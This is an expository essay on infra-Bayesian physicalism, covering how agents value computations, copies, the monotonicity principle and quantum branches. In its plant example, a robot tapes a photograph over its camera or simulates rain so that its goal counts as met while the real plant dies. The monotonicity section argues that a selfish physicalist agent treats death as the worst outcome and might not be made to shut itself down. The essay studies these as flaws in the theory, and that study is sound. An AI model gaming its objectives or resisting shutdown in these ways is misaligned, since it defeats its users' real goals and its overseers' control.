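If the world runs one copy of the agent for its full life, the formula gives the loss of that life. If the record breaks off, the formula uses the worst continuation. For example, suppose a life lasts three days and the loss is the number of days in pain. A single copy that has one painless day and then stops running has a loss of 2. Wyeth and Hutter's cautious rule for incomplete histories uses the same convention. If there are several copies, the formula takes the minimum of their losses, so the best-off copy determines the result.

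### A plant that nobody sees

To value something it does not observe, the agent needs a program that defines how that thing behaves. The robot that looks after a plant could have a program $T$, which takes the plant's state, the robot's action and an outside influence such as the weather, and returns the plant's next state. A rule $E$ gives the picture that each state produces. A history that includes the plant's states counts as real if it meets three conditions:

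1. The robot has experienced the actions and observations in it.
2. Each picture is the one that $E$ gives for the state at that time.
3. Each state is the one that $T$ returns for the previous step, and the world settles this result.

The loss is again the loss of the best real history, and if that history breaks off, it is assumed to continue in the worst possible way. Kosoy and Appel stress that $T$ is part of the definition of a state, not a claim about physics. The robot's hypotheses may describe the world in terms of quantum fields and never mention plants, as long as the world's state depends on what $T$ returns.

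Taping a photograph over the camera no longer helps by itself, because $T$ returns "wilted" if the robot doesn't water the plant and the weather is dry, whatever the picture shows. But the robot could tape up the photograph and then run $T$ on a computer with rain as the weather. The world would then settle that a plant left out in the rain stays healthy. The history in which rain kept the plant alive would meet all three conditions, even though the plant in the room died.

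Kosoy said on AXRP that anyone who accepts the theory accepts that there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. A physicalist agent that wants paperclips wants the world to run computations of a physics in which there are many paperclips, and it does not care what runs them. Filan asked whether an agent could prefer a quantum world that simulates a classical one to a classical world that simulates a quantum one, and Kosoy replied that it could not. She said that one can object to this view, or find it liberating because it removes puzzles about how a simulated thing differs from a real one. But somebody who wants the plant in her own room to live is not indifferent between the plant and a simulation of it, so the definition lets her robot substitute something easier for what she wants.

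*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that a computation counts the same whether it runs in a brain, a supercomputer or the agent's own mind. An agent that expects a loss from running some computation would therefore avoid simulating it in detail while planning and would rely on rough rules about its results instead.

### A patch of the Game of Life

Kosoy and Appel also define the loss for an agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life. The programs in this example calculate a cell's state some number of steps ahead from the block of cells that can influence it. A patch is a finite set of cells at particular times, with a state for each. To count as real, a patch must include, for every cell in it, all the earlier cells that could have influenced that cell. The state of each later cell must also match what the programs return from the states at each earlier time, and the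 world must settle these results.

In the Game of Life, a cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, or if it is already on and exactly two of them are. Suppose the loss is 0 if a certain cell is on at time 1, and 1 otherwise. A patch that includes this cell at time 1 must also include the three-by-three block around it at time 0. If the middle row of the block is on and the other six cells are off, the central cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on.

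If the world runs this calculation, every assignment in $\alpha$ gives "on", the patch of ten cells is real, and the loss is 0. If the world runs no Life calculations at all, some assignments in $\alpha$ give "on" and others "off", so no state for the cell at time 1 agrees with all of them. Every real patch then lies within time 0. The worst continuation turns the cell off, and the loss is 1.

To follow the cell to time 2, we need 25 cells at time 0, nine at time 1 and one at time 2. The world must settle eleven results: nine for the block at time 1, one for the step from that block to the final cell, and one for calculating the final cell in two steps directly from time 0. A glider returns to its original shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Following its three-by-three block to the end of this cycle takes a patch of 285 cells in total.

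Cells at time 0 have no past, so a patch confined to time 0 is real no matter what it contains. An agent whose loss counted gliders at time 0 would be satisfied in any world, including one that runs nothing. The agent has a reason to act only if its loss concerns later times.

### Diamonds

A theory of physics resembles a cellular automaton, so Kosoy and Appel suggest treating diamonds the same way. The designer picks a theory in which she can define diamond. She might choose classical physics and define diamond by its chemical properties, or quantum mechanics and define it by its molecular structure. The two definitions may agree in our universe but disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition. Knightian uncertainty can represent any events the theory leaves undetermined. A history containing diamonds is real if the world runs the theory's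 calculations from the appropriate starting conditions.

Kosoy and Appel leave open how to handle a stochastic theory. Such a theory gives several possible next states with probabilities, rather than the one result a program returns for each input, so there is no single result for the world to determine.

Another difficulty arises if the designer's theory is only approximately true. Suppose her program treats carbon atoms as balls joined by springs, and real atoms differ from its predictions in the fifth decimal place. The world's state depends on the true laws and may not depend on the program's exact output. If it doesn't, no long history of the program is real, and every policy receives the worst loss. Soares's diamond-maker had a similar problem when it adopted a nuclear model and every outcome scored zero. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the computations a world runs may not include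 the ones relevant to diamond. The designer could write a coarser program that tracks only the mass of diamond to the nearest gram, but she would have to know that real diamonds behave as it predicts.

Kosoy and Appel think human values have roughly the same form as the diamond-maker's, but with an implicit theory of people in place of a theory of physics. On AXRP, Kosoy suggested that a person could value computations that represent other people, or a single computation that represents a whole society and how its members interact. Nobody has written such a program. The objection about approximate theories is also stronger here, because any theory of people is rougher than a theory of atoms.

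### Comparing a program with random policies

The score takes the agent's program $G$ as fixed and varies its policy, although the program in fact determines the policy. To evaluate the program itself, Kosoy and Appel ask how often a policy picked at random would do at least as well. Let $G^{*}$ be the policy that the program actually carries out, and let $\xi$ be a probability distribution over policies. With logarithms to base 2, the program's physicalist intelligence is

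$$g(G)=-\log_2\ \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\bigl[\text{Score}_G(\pi)\le\text{Score}_G(G^{*})\bigr]$$

The subscript is there because the score depends on the program, since the fair condition refers to the program's earlier runs and a selfish loss function refers to its source code. Suppose an agent has two actions to choose from after each of five possible histories, and $\xi$ gives its 32 policies equal probability. The program's intelligence is 5 if no other policy does as well as its own, and 3 if three others do.

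The program's policy is always among the policies that do at least as well as it does, so the program's intelligence can't exceed $-\log_2\xi(G^{*})$. Kosoy and Appel suggest a distribution that favours simple policies. Under that distribution, a program can have high intelligence only if its policy is complicated, and a program with the best possible policy has low intelligence if that policy is simple.

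The measure compares a program with other policies it might have had, not with other programs. Suppose people dislike a program's tangled code, so the world adds a loss of 1 to everything the program does. All the program's scores rise by 1, but its intelligence stays the same. Two programs can therefore have equal intelligence even when one has clearly worse consequences, whereas Orseau and Ring's formula would distinguish them.

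There is no physicalist counterpart of AIXI. The intelligence measure is never infinite, so it does not identify a perfect agent, and it does not apply to uncomputable agents because they have no source code. Kosoy and Appel considered a broader class of agents, but the definition of a perfect one would be circular, because its policy must have the lowest score and the score depends on the agent that has the policy. They see no obvious solution. They expect, but have not proved, that with an unlimited time horizon there are agents of arbitrarily high finite intelligence. Such an agent would obtain its own source code and then search through policies until it found one very close to the best.

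Kosoy later pointed out that more than one program can fit a self-referential description of this kind, so the theory may recommend several policies for the same problem. She also responded to the objection that people do not know their own source code. Someone who uses the theory for advice can follow a procedure that looks up its own code. Someone who uses it to measure an agent's intelligence needs to know the agent's code, but the agent itself does not need to know it.

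### Agents that do have a boundary

If an agent really is separate from its environment, a physicalist evaluation should agree with the ordinary one. Kosoy and Appel prove that it does under certain conditions. They take a rule $W$ that gives, for each policy, a set of probability distributions over complete lives, in the way that a set of ordinary environments would. To turn $W$ into a physicalist hypothesis, they treat complete lives as the physical states and allow complete Knightian uncertainty about the policy. For a selfish agent with loss $\ell$, the result is

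$$\text{Score}(\pi)=\max_{\theta\in W(\pi)}\ \sum_{d}\theta(d)\,\ell(d)$$

which is the ordinary worst-case expected loss.

Suppose an agent opens a left or a right door, sees a green or a red room, and then either raises a hand or doesn't. Its program can receive five histories: the empty one at the start and the four combinations of door and room. If the agent goes left, sees green and raises its hand, the world has run the program on two of these histories. The set $\alpha$ contains the eight policies that agree with these two actions, and the loss is that of the agent's actual life. If the left door leads to a green room with probability 0.7, and the loss is 0 for green and 1 for red, going left scores 0.3, the same as for an agent outside the world.

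The theorem requires that what happens depends only on the actions the agent actually takes, and that the agent's computer, if it has one, reports true results. Together, these conditions prevent the agent from using the computer to simulate itself on any history except its own past. A second theorem allows the computer to run other programs, provided that the agent's beliefs about their results do not depend on its policy.

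The agreement fails when the world contains a predictor that runs the agent's program in situations that never arise. Suppose the agent doesn't win a prize draw, which gives a loss of 1, but a predictor runs the agent's program on a history in which it wins, which gives a loss of 0. An agent outside the world has a loss of 1. A selfish physicalist agent has experienced both histories, and its loss is that of its best-off copy, which is 0. Kosoy and Appel call this an artefact and expect that agents who are not selfish can avoid it, for example by counting only copies in what they call baseline reality. They leave the details to later work.

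This failure matters because predictors were a main reason for putting the agent inside the world. The theorems show that physicalism gives the ordinary answer where the ordinary method already worked, but they don't support its answers in Newcomb's problem or counterfactual mugging.

### What the theory does not yet say about learning

Regret is the extra loss an agent incurs because it did not know the truth from the start. A learning theory would show that this regret stays small, but Kosoy and Appel proved no such result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the missing link with learning theory "the biggest hole" and notes that physicalist regret still needs a definition.

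On AXRP, Kosoy described the kind of simple result she thought was within reach. If the agent can do an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, and the experiment adds almost nothing to its loss, then its loss should be about as low as if it had known all along. The same should hold for a computation that it can run without adding to its loss. These assumptions are demanding for a physicalist agent, because its loss depends on which computations the world runs, and running a computation changes that.

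The theory does not define the prior. Kosoy suggested adapting AIXI's simplicity prior by giving each machine access to an oracle whose answers are subject to Knightian uncertainty. A physicalist agent would be uncomputable with a prior as broad as AIXI's, but it might be practical with a very restricted one.

In later notes, Kosoy proposes that the agent learn mathematics but not physics. Experiments on the physical world can be traps, mistakes the agent can never undo, so no agent can be sure of learning about physics safely. With enough computing power, an agent can learn what programs return, as long as it can ignore the side effects of running them. Kosoy's agent therefore keeps a fixed prior about which computations the world runs, given the outputs of all programs, and learns about the outputs.

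Her agent has three parts. A simulator runs whatever programs the learner asks for. The learner studies the results for a training period of length $\tau$ and then writes a program for the controller, which deals with the outside world. Let $\mu$ be a rule that gives the learner a policy for each training length. Let $E_\tau(\pi)$ be the worst-case expected loss if the learner uses policy $\pi$ at length $\tau$ and follows $\mu$ at all shorter lengths. The rule $\mu$ learns successfully if, for every hypothesis about mathematics in a given class,

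$$\sum_{\tau<N}\tilde E_\tau(\mu)\ \le\ \sum_{\tau<N}\Bigl(\min_{\pi}E_\tau(\pi)+q_\tau\,\epsilon_N\Bigr)$$

Here $q_\tau$ is the upper probability that the world contains at least one copy of the agent that has followed $\mu$ so far, and $\epsilon_N$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. The factor $q_\tau$ means the agent must do well even in worlds where it was unlikely to exist.

The tilde marks a more lenient version of the loss, which Kosoy needs because the learner must choose some experiments at random. If it chose them predictably, the worst case would be a world that behaves differently in exactly the cases it checks. But if a random choice misleads the learner one time in a million, and the world runs ten million copies of it, about ten will be misled, and the worst case can be a world where these errors make the loss high. The lenient loss is the smallest value, over all policies $\pi$,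 of $E_\tau(\pi)$ plus the distance between $\pi$ and the learner's own policy, so it is low whenever the learner's policy is close to one with a low loss.

Kosoy's condition also changes how the agent chooses. In the earlier example where the predictor uses a distant digit of $\pi$ instead of a coin, Kosoy expects that the agent will not pay if the predictor keeps using the same digit as training gets longer, and will pay if the predictor uses a new digit each time, in a suitable sense of "new". She thinks this may resolve the conflict between learning and choosing a policy in advance, but leaves the exact conditions for further research.

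Kosoy offers the condition as a target for learners but gives no learner that provably meets it. The condition also leaves out part of what the agent is supposed to value. An agent that values gliders could fill its simulator with them during training, and none of them would count. Kosoy defends this on the same grounds as Yudkowsky and Soares's notion of a fair problem, in which an agent's results should depend on its decisions and not on how it reaches them. But for a physicalist agent, the computations it runs while thinking are as real as any others. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests a smaller exemption, in which the agent disregards only the harm done by computations on a single trusted computer.

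## Copies, non-existence and the monotonicity requirement

AIXI assumes that exactly one agent exists, the one that receives its observations. A physicalist agent does not assume this, and its hypotheses may describe worlds that run its program once, many times or not at all. An agent that cares about its own experiences therefore needs a view on how much a second copy matters and how bad it is for no copy to exist. A reward signal is not enough to determine this, because two copies with the same policy may see different things and receive different rewards. This question did not arise for the absent-minded driver, since both junctions contributed to a single payoff.

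### Three ways to count copies

Suppose an agent gives each complete life a loss between 0 and 10. It compares three worlds: one with a single copy whose loss is 3, one with two copies whose losses are 1 and 7, and one with no copies.

| World | Sum of losses | Average loss | Loss of best-off copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two copies (1 and 7) | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| No copy | 0 | undefined | needs a convention |

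An agent that sums losses prefers the empty world only because the scale assigns zero loss to a perfect life. If it summed benefits, counting each life as 10 minus its loss, the worlds would be worth 7, 12 and 0, and the empty world would come last. Shifting every reward by a constant had a similar effect on agents that treat missing probability as death. An agent that sums over copies therefore has to specify which lives are exactly as good as no life.

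Averaging avoids this choice but has odd effects. Removing the worse-off copy lowers the average loss from 4 to 1, even if the remaining copy gains nothing. Adding a copy with a loss of 5 to a world whose only copy has a loss of 7 also counts as an improvement.

Kosoy and Appel's 2021 theory uses the loss of the best-off copy, so the second world scores 1 whether the other copy's loss is 1, 7 or 10. This rule also rewards reckless gambling. If a life is equally likely to have a loss of 0 or 10, the expected loss with one copy is 5. With ten copies whose losses are independent, the best-off copy has a loss of 10 with probability 1 in 1,024. The expected loss is then about 0.01, even though on average five of the ten copies have the worst possible life.

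### Treating the rule as part of the agent's values

Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) makes the choice among such rules depend on what the agent values. It uses a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which a machine creates one copy of Beauty if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. No copy knows how the coin landed. Each may pay £$x$ for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Since the copies reason identically, they all make the same decision.

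If they buy, they lose £$x$ on heads, and each makes £$(1-x)$ on tails. A Beauty who cares about the total wealth of her copies therefore expects

$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)=1-\tfrac32x$$

and buys at any price below 67 pence. A Beauty who cares about their average wealth expects $\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12(1-x)=\tfrac12-x$, and buys only below 50 pence.

Philosophers usually treat this as a dispute about belief. Some hold that Beauty should give tails a probability of 2/3 because two of the three possible copies exist on tails, and others that she should stay at 1/2. The two prices match these probabilities, but the calculation uses only the coin's known chance of one half and a rule for valuing copies. Beauty need not be altruistic in general. *Anthropic decision theory* points out that she can prefer having a chocolate bar herself to letting Cinderella have it, as long as she does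 not mind which of her copies gets it.

In this bet, an agent that cares only about its best-off copy pays the same price as one that averages over its copies, because both copies on tails are equally rich. The two rules give different results when some copies are better off than others, as in the table.

### Learning when copies multiply

Copying also affects what an agent can learn from experience. In a note on reinforcement learning, Kosoy considers a population of robots in an environment that can duplicate them. If the environment makes ten copies of every robot that sees a certain signal, that signal will be much more common in the memory of a randomly chosen robot than in the physical world.

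Suppose there are two states, A and B. A robot in A moves to B, and a robot in B is replaced by two robots, one in A and one in B. At the start there is one robot, in A. After two steps there are two robots, one that remembers the sequence A, B, A and one that remembers A, B, B. After three steps there are three robots, and two of them have memories that begin A, B, B, so no single probability for that sequence is right for a typical robot at both times.

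In this example the share settles at about 62%, so one ordinary hypothesis fits all late times. Kosoy shows that this fails when the robots can choose how to multiply. Suppose one action puts each robot in state A or B by a fair coin toss, a second duplicates only robots in A, and a third duplicates only robots in B. Two-thirds of the later population remember a toss that came up A if the robots always follow the toss with the second action, but only one-third do if they always follow it with the third. The apparent chance that a past toss came up A thus depends on a later action, much as the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem seem to depend on a later choice.

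Kosoy's solution is a hypothesis with Knightian uncertainty. An imaginary adversary picks a time and guesses the robots' policy, simulates the population up to that time, and draws one robot at random. The agent then experiences that robot's history. If the agent departs from the guessed policy, or if the chosen time passes, it gets the maximum reward, so the adversary gains nothing by guessing wrong. This hypothesis matches what the average robot sees at every time. If the robots can learn it, Kosoy expects their average reward to approach the best achievable, though she has not checked this.

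She adds that the same should hold for any fixed way of weighting the robots, so a theory of learning does not need a rule for counting minds. But this claim is about beliefs and leaves open Armstrong's question about values. The robots still maximise an average over the late population, so if the environment can also remove robots, a policy that gets unlucky ones removed will score well.

### Why extra computations can never hurt

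Kosoy and Appel's theory does not leave the agent free to answer that question as it likes. The restriction comes from the bridge transform.

The world runs more programs when the physical state leaves open a smaller set $\alpha$ of output assignments. Take any contribution the transform allows, and shrink some of its sets $\alpha$ while keeping the true assignment $y$ inside them. To test the new contribution, the agent changes outputs, deletes the weight that falls outside $\alpha$, and checks that the original belief contains what remains. With smaller sets, the agent deletes at least as much weight, so what remains is no larger than before. The original belief contains every contribution smaller than one it already contains, so the new contribution also passes the test. The transform therefore never rules out that more programs are running.

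A physicalist agent judges by the worst case. If running more programs would raise the loss, the worst case includes those programs whether or not there is any evidence of them. The agent thus behaves as if its loss function $L$ were

$$\bar L(y,\alpha)=\max_{\alpha'\subseteq\alpha,\ y\in\alpha'}L(y,\alpha')$$

Kosoy and Appel prove that replacing $L$ with $\bar L$ does not change any worst-case expectation under the transformed belief. Suppose an agent assigns a loss of 9 to a world that runs some program and 2 to a world that does not. Then $\bar L$ is 9 in both cases, and the agent has no reason to prevent the program from running.

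For a fixed $y$, $\bar L$ never rises as the world runs more computations. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle and propose requiring it of $L$ from the start, since any other feature of $L$ makes no difference.

The loss of the best-off copy meets the requirement, because adding a copy can never raise the minimum loss. Averages and sums of losses do not, because adding a copy with a loss of 7 can raise both. A sum of benefits meets it as long as no life has a negative benefit. Kosoy has said that she and Appel preferred the minimum because a sum seemed more extreme.

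### The red room and the green room

Kosoy illustrates the requirement with an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It has no memory, so these are its only possible experiences. Ignoring partial dependence between programs, the world may run the agent in neither room ($\varnothing$), in the red room only ($R$), in the green room only ($G$), or in both ($RG$). The requirement then amounts to four inequalities:

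$$L(\varnothing)\ge L(R)\qquad L(\varnothing)\ge L(G)\qquad L(R)\ge L(RG)\qquad L(G)\ge L(RG)$$

Seeing neither room must be the worst case and seeing both the best. The inequalities do not determine how large the differences are, and some may be zero.

Suppose the red room is a torture chamber and the green room is pleasant. The agent wants to rank non-existence between the two rooms and to treat having one copy in each room as no better than non-existence. The table compares these intended losses with the losses that guide its choices.

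| Rooms in which the world runs the agent | Intended loss | Effective loss $\bar L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Red only | 10 | 10 |
| Green only | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The agent no longer prefers non-existence to torture. If one copy is already in the green room, the agent also has no reason to stop someone from creating a second copy in the red room.

For a selfish agent, then, death is always the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never be bad. Kosoy and Appel note that this is a reason to doubt that a selfish physicalist agent could be made to shut itself down. An agent with wider concerns must treat the destruction of everything it cares about as the worst outcome, and it can never consider it harmful to create a separate world, however much suffering that world contains.

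Most people think that some lives are worse than no life and that it would be better not to create some possible worlds. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy called its conflict with these preferences the strongest objection to it.

### Four responses

Kosoy and Appel offer four responses, roughly in order of how plausible they find them. One is that perhaps perfect physicalists must obey the requirement, but people are not perfect physicalists, since for most of history they have thought of their own minds as metaphysically special. A theory of human values might then need an extra rule to predict, for instance, which of several copies a person will experience being. But a rule that picks out one copy would restore much of the privilege that physicalism was meant to remove.

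The formalism may instead be wrong. Kosoy and Appel mention an easy repair, keeping only the maximal points of the transform, but point out that it breaks the rule that better information should narrow the agent's beliefs. They expect this to harm learning as well.

They also suggest that apparent preferences for death may be beliefs about what follows it. No living agent has experienced death, so an agent should give some probability to an afterlife. If it gives 20% to an afterlife with a loss of 0 and 80% to real death with a loss of 10, dying has an expected loss of 8, and the agent will choose it over a life with a loss of 9. This doesn't explain why someone who is sure that death is final may still prefer it to years of torture.

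The remaining response is to accept the requirement and its consequences. One reader of the theory offered some support for this by suggesting that evolution gave people such a strong aversion to intense suffering that, as a side effect, it sometimes outweighs their wish to exist. Even if the preference arose that way, it could still be coherent. Someone who ranks non-existence above torture violates neither Savage's axioms nor the Jeffrey-Bolker ones, so the theory's defenders need to explain why it cannot represent her preferences.

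Kosoy and Appel also consider how much harm the requirement would do in practice if an AI system learned a person's loss function and acted on the restricted version. They think the results would usually be close to what the person wants. The system might choose wrongly if the only options were total destruction and something worse, or if it created several separate worlds, some good and some bad. They see little incentive for it to create such worlds, but say the question needs more careful analysis.

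### The conservative bridge transform

In April 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, written by Ogren with mathematics by Kosoy, presented a new version of the transform that drops the requirement. It ranks contributions by how little they have the world run. One contribution is above another if moving weight to larger sets $\alpha$, or adding weight, turns the lower one into the higher one. The conservative transform then works as follows:

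1. Apply the original transform.
2. Keep only the maximal contributions, those with no other allowed contribution above them.
3. Apply every rule for replacing one assignment of outputs with another to these contributions, delete the weight that falls outside $\alpha$, and include the results.
4. Include all mixtures and limits of what is now in the set.
5. Include every contribution that results from removing weight, but not those that result from shrinking $\alpha$.

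The second step removes the unsupported possibility that more programs are running. In the earlier example, where a lamp partly depends on a program, the original transform allows any probability from 0.6 to 1 that the world runs the program. Under the conservative transform, every contribution with a total weight of one gives exactly 0.6. If the lamp has no connection with the program, the agent concludes that the world does not run it.

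The third step restores a condition that the original transform also satisfies. If a belief treats several outputs as open, it must allow each of them to be the true one. For example, if it allows assignment 1 to be true in a world that leaves assignments 1, 2 and 3 open, it must also allow 2 or 3 to be true in such a world. According to Ogren, this means that a hypothesis cannot contain the knowledge that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the world calculates it.

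Suppose a hypothesis implies that the world runs the agent exactly when a certain digit of $\pi$ is even. Ogren proves that the condition implies that, under this hypothesis, the world must also settle whether the digit is even. This is reasonable, because the agent's existence is then a physical trace of the answer.

With the new transform, an agent can believe that a program is not running, so the worst case is no longer a world full of unwanted computations. The agent in the red and green rooms can use its intended losses and prefer non-existence to torture. A selfish agent can care about the sum or the average over its copies instead of only the best-off one. The theory thus leaves the choice of rule to the agent's values, as Armstrong does.

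### What the repair costs

The conservative transform closely resembles the easy repair that Kosoy and Appel warned about, and their objection about consistency still applies. Ogren acknowledges in a footnote that narrowing a belief before applying the transform can add possibilities to the result. In the footnote's example, one program has two possible outputs and there is only one physical state. An agent with no idea of the output is certain that the world does not run the program, but once it learns the output, it is certain that the world does. Under the original transform, the agent would have allowed for both cases at first, and learning the output would only have ruled one out.

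The conservative transform worsens the earlier disagreement between Ann, who knows what a program returns, and Ben, who doesn't. Under the original transform, Ben allows that the program may be running, but under the conservative one he is certain that it isn't, while Ann believes it is.

Adding physical detail causes the same trouble. Suppose an agent assigns a loss of 10 to worlds that run a certain program and 0 to all others. If its description of a machine includes only an unconnected lamp, it expects no loss. Adding a memory cell that stores the program's output to the description raises the expected loss to 10, so the agent's first belief had ruled out the truth. Under the original transform, a more detailed description never raises the worst-case expected loss.

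It is still unknown whether this spoils learning. Kosoy and Appel only expected that it would, and Ogren gives no result either way. The worry is reasonable because the agent's physical description will nearly always be incomplete, so a hypothesis that treats every unmentioned computation as absent may be false. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses were meant to avoid this problem. The choice between the two transforms is therefore between an agent that cannot object to any computation and one whose beliefs about computations can reverse when it learns more.

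### Branches in quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics can test how the theory handles copies, because physicists disagree about whether a measurement produces them. In the Copenhagen interpretation, a measurement has one result, with the probability given by the Born rule, and the quantum state collapses to match it. In the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs in its own branch, with a copy of the observer in each.

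The physicalist answer falls between the two. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows that measuring even a single two-state system prevents the agent from being certain that only one copy of it exists. In Kosoy's summary, the world runs the agent in some branches but not all, and each combination has a definite probability. She also expects every copy's long-run statistics to agree with the Born rule in ordinary conditions.

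A branch can also end without a continuation. In standard quantum mechanics, an observer who sees the first part of a sequence of results goes on to see one of its possible completions. The physicalist agent, however, may be more likely to exist on the first part than on all the completions together. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* compares this to branches "disappearing". For a selfish agent, such an ending counts as death and is therefore as bad as the worst continuation, unless a luckier copy survives elsewhere.

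The best-off-copy rule makes the agent more optimistic than the Born rule would. Suppose two results are equally likely, one with a loss of 0 and the other with a loss of 1, so the usual expected loss is 0.5. If there is a 20% chance that the world runs a copy of the agent for both results, and a 40% chance for each result alone, the physicalist loss is 0.4, because the copy with a loss of 1 does not count when a copy with a loss of 0 exists.

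This difference can persist however long the agent lives. If the first measurement determines the loss at every later step, the agent continues to underestimate its average loss per step. If the agent can get from any observed state to any other, the lowest achievable loss per step is the same under both accounts in the long run. Even without that condition, a policy that is nearly optimal in the long run under one account is nearly optimal under the other. In the measurement example, the agent gives the lucky branch too much weight, but this does not affect its later choices because it cannot change the first result.

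The two accounts give different advice in a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle and acts on the result, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including the friend. If the friend thinks her measurement collapsed the state, her prediction of Wigner's result differs from his, because he treats the laboratory as a quantum system that has not collapsed. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives her a loss that depends on what Wigner sees, and the best policy then depends on whether the state collapsed. The physicalist agent chooses the policy that is best if it did not, so Wigner and his friend can agree on what she should do.

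All these results use the original transform, so they all have the monotonicity requirement. Ogren notes that several of the proofs depend on the requirement and leaves a non-monotonic treatment to future research. New proofs may not be enough, because the construction of the quantum model also relies on the original transform. The model covers every quantity that somebody could measure by intersecting the beliefs that result from finite sets of measurements. This makes sense when adding a measurement only narrows the belief, as it does under the original transform. Under the conservative transform, an added measurement can introduce possibilities that the smaller set excluded, so the intersection might leave out the truth.
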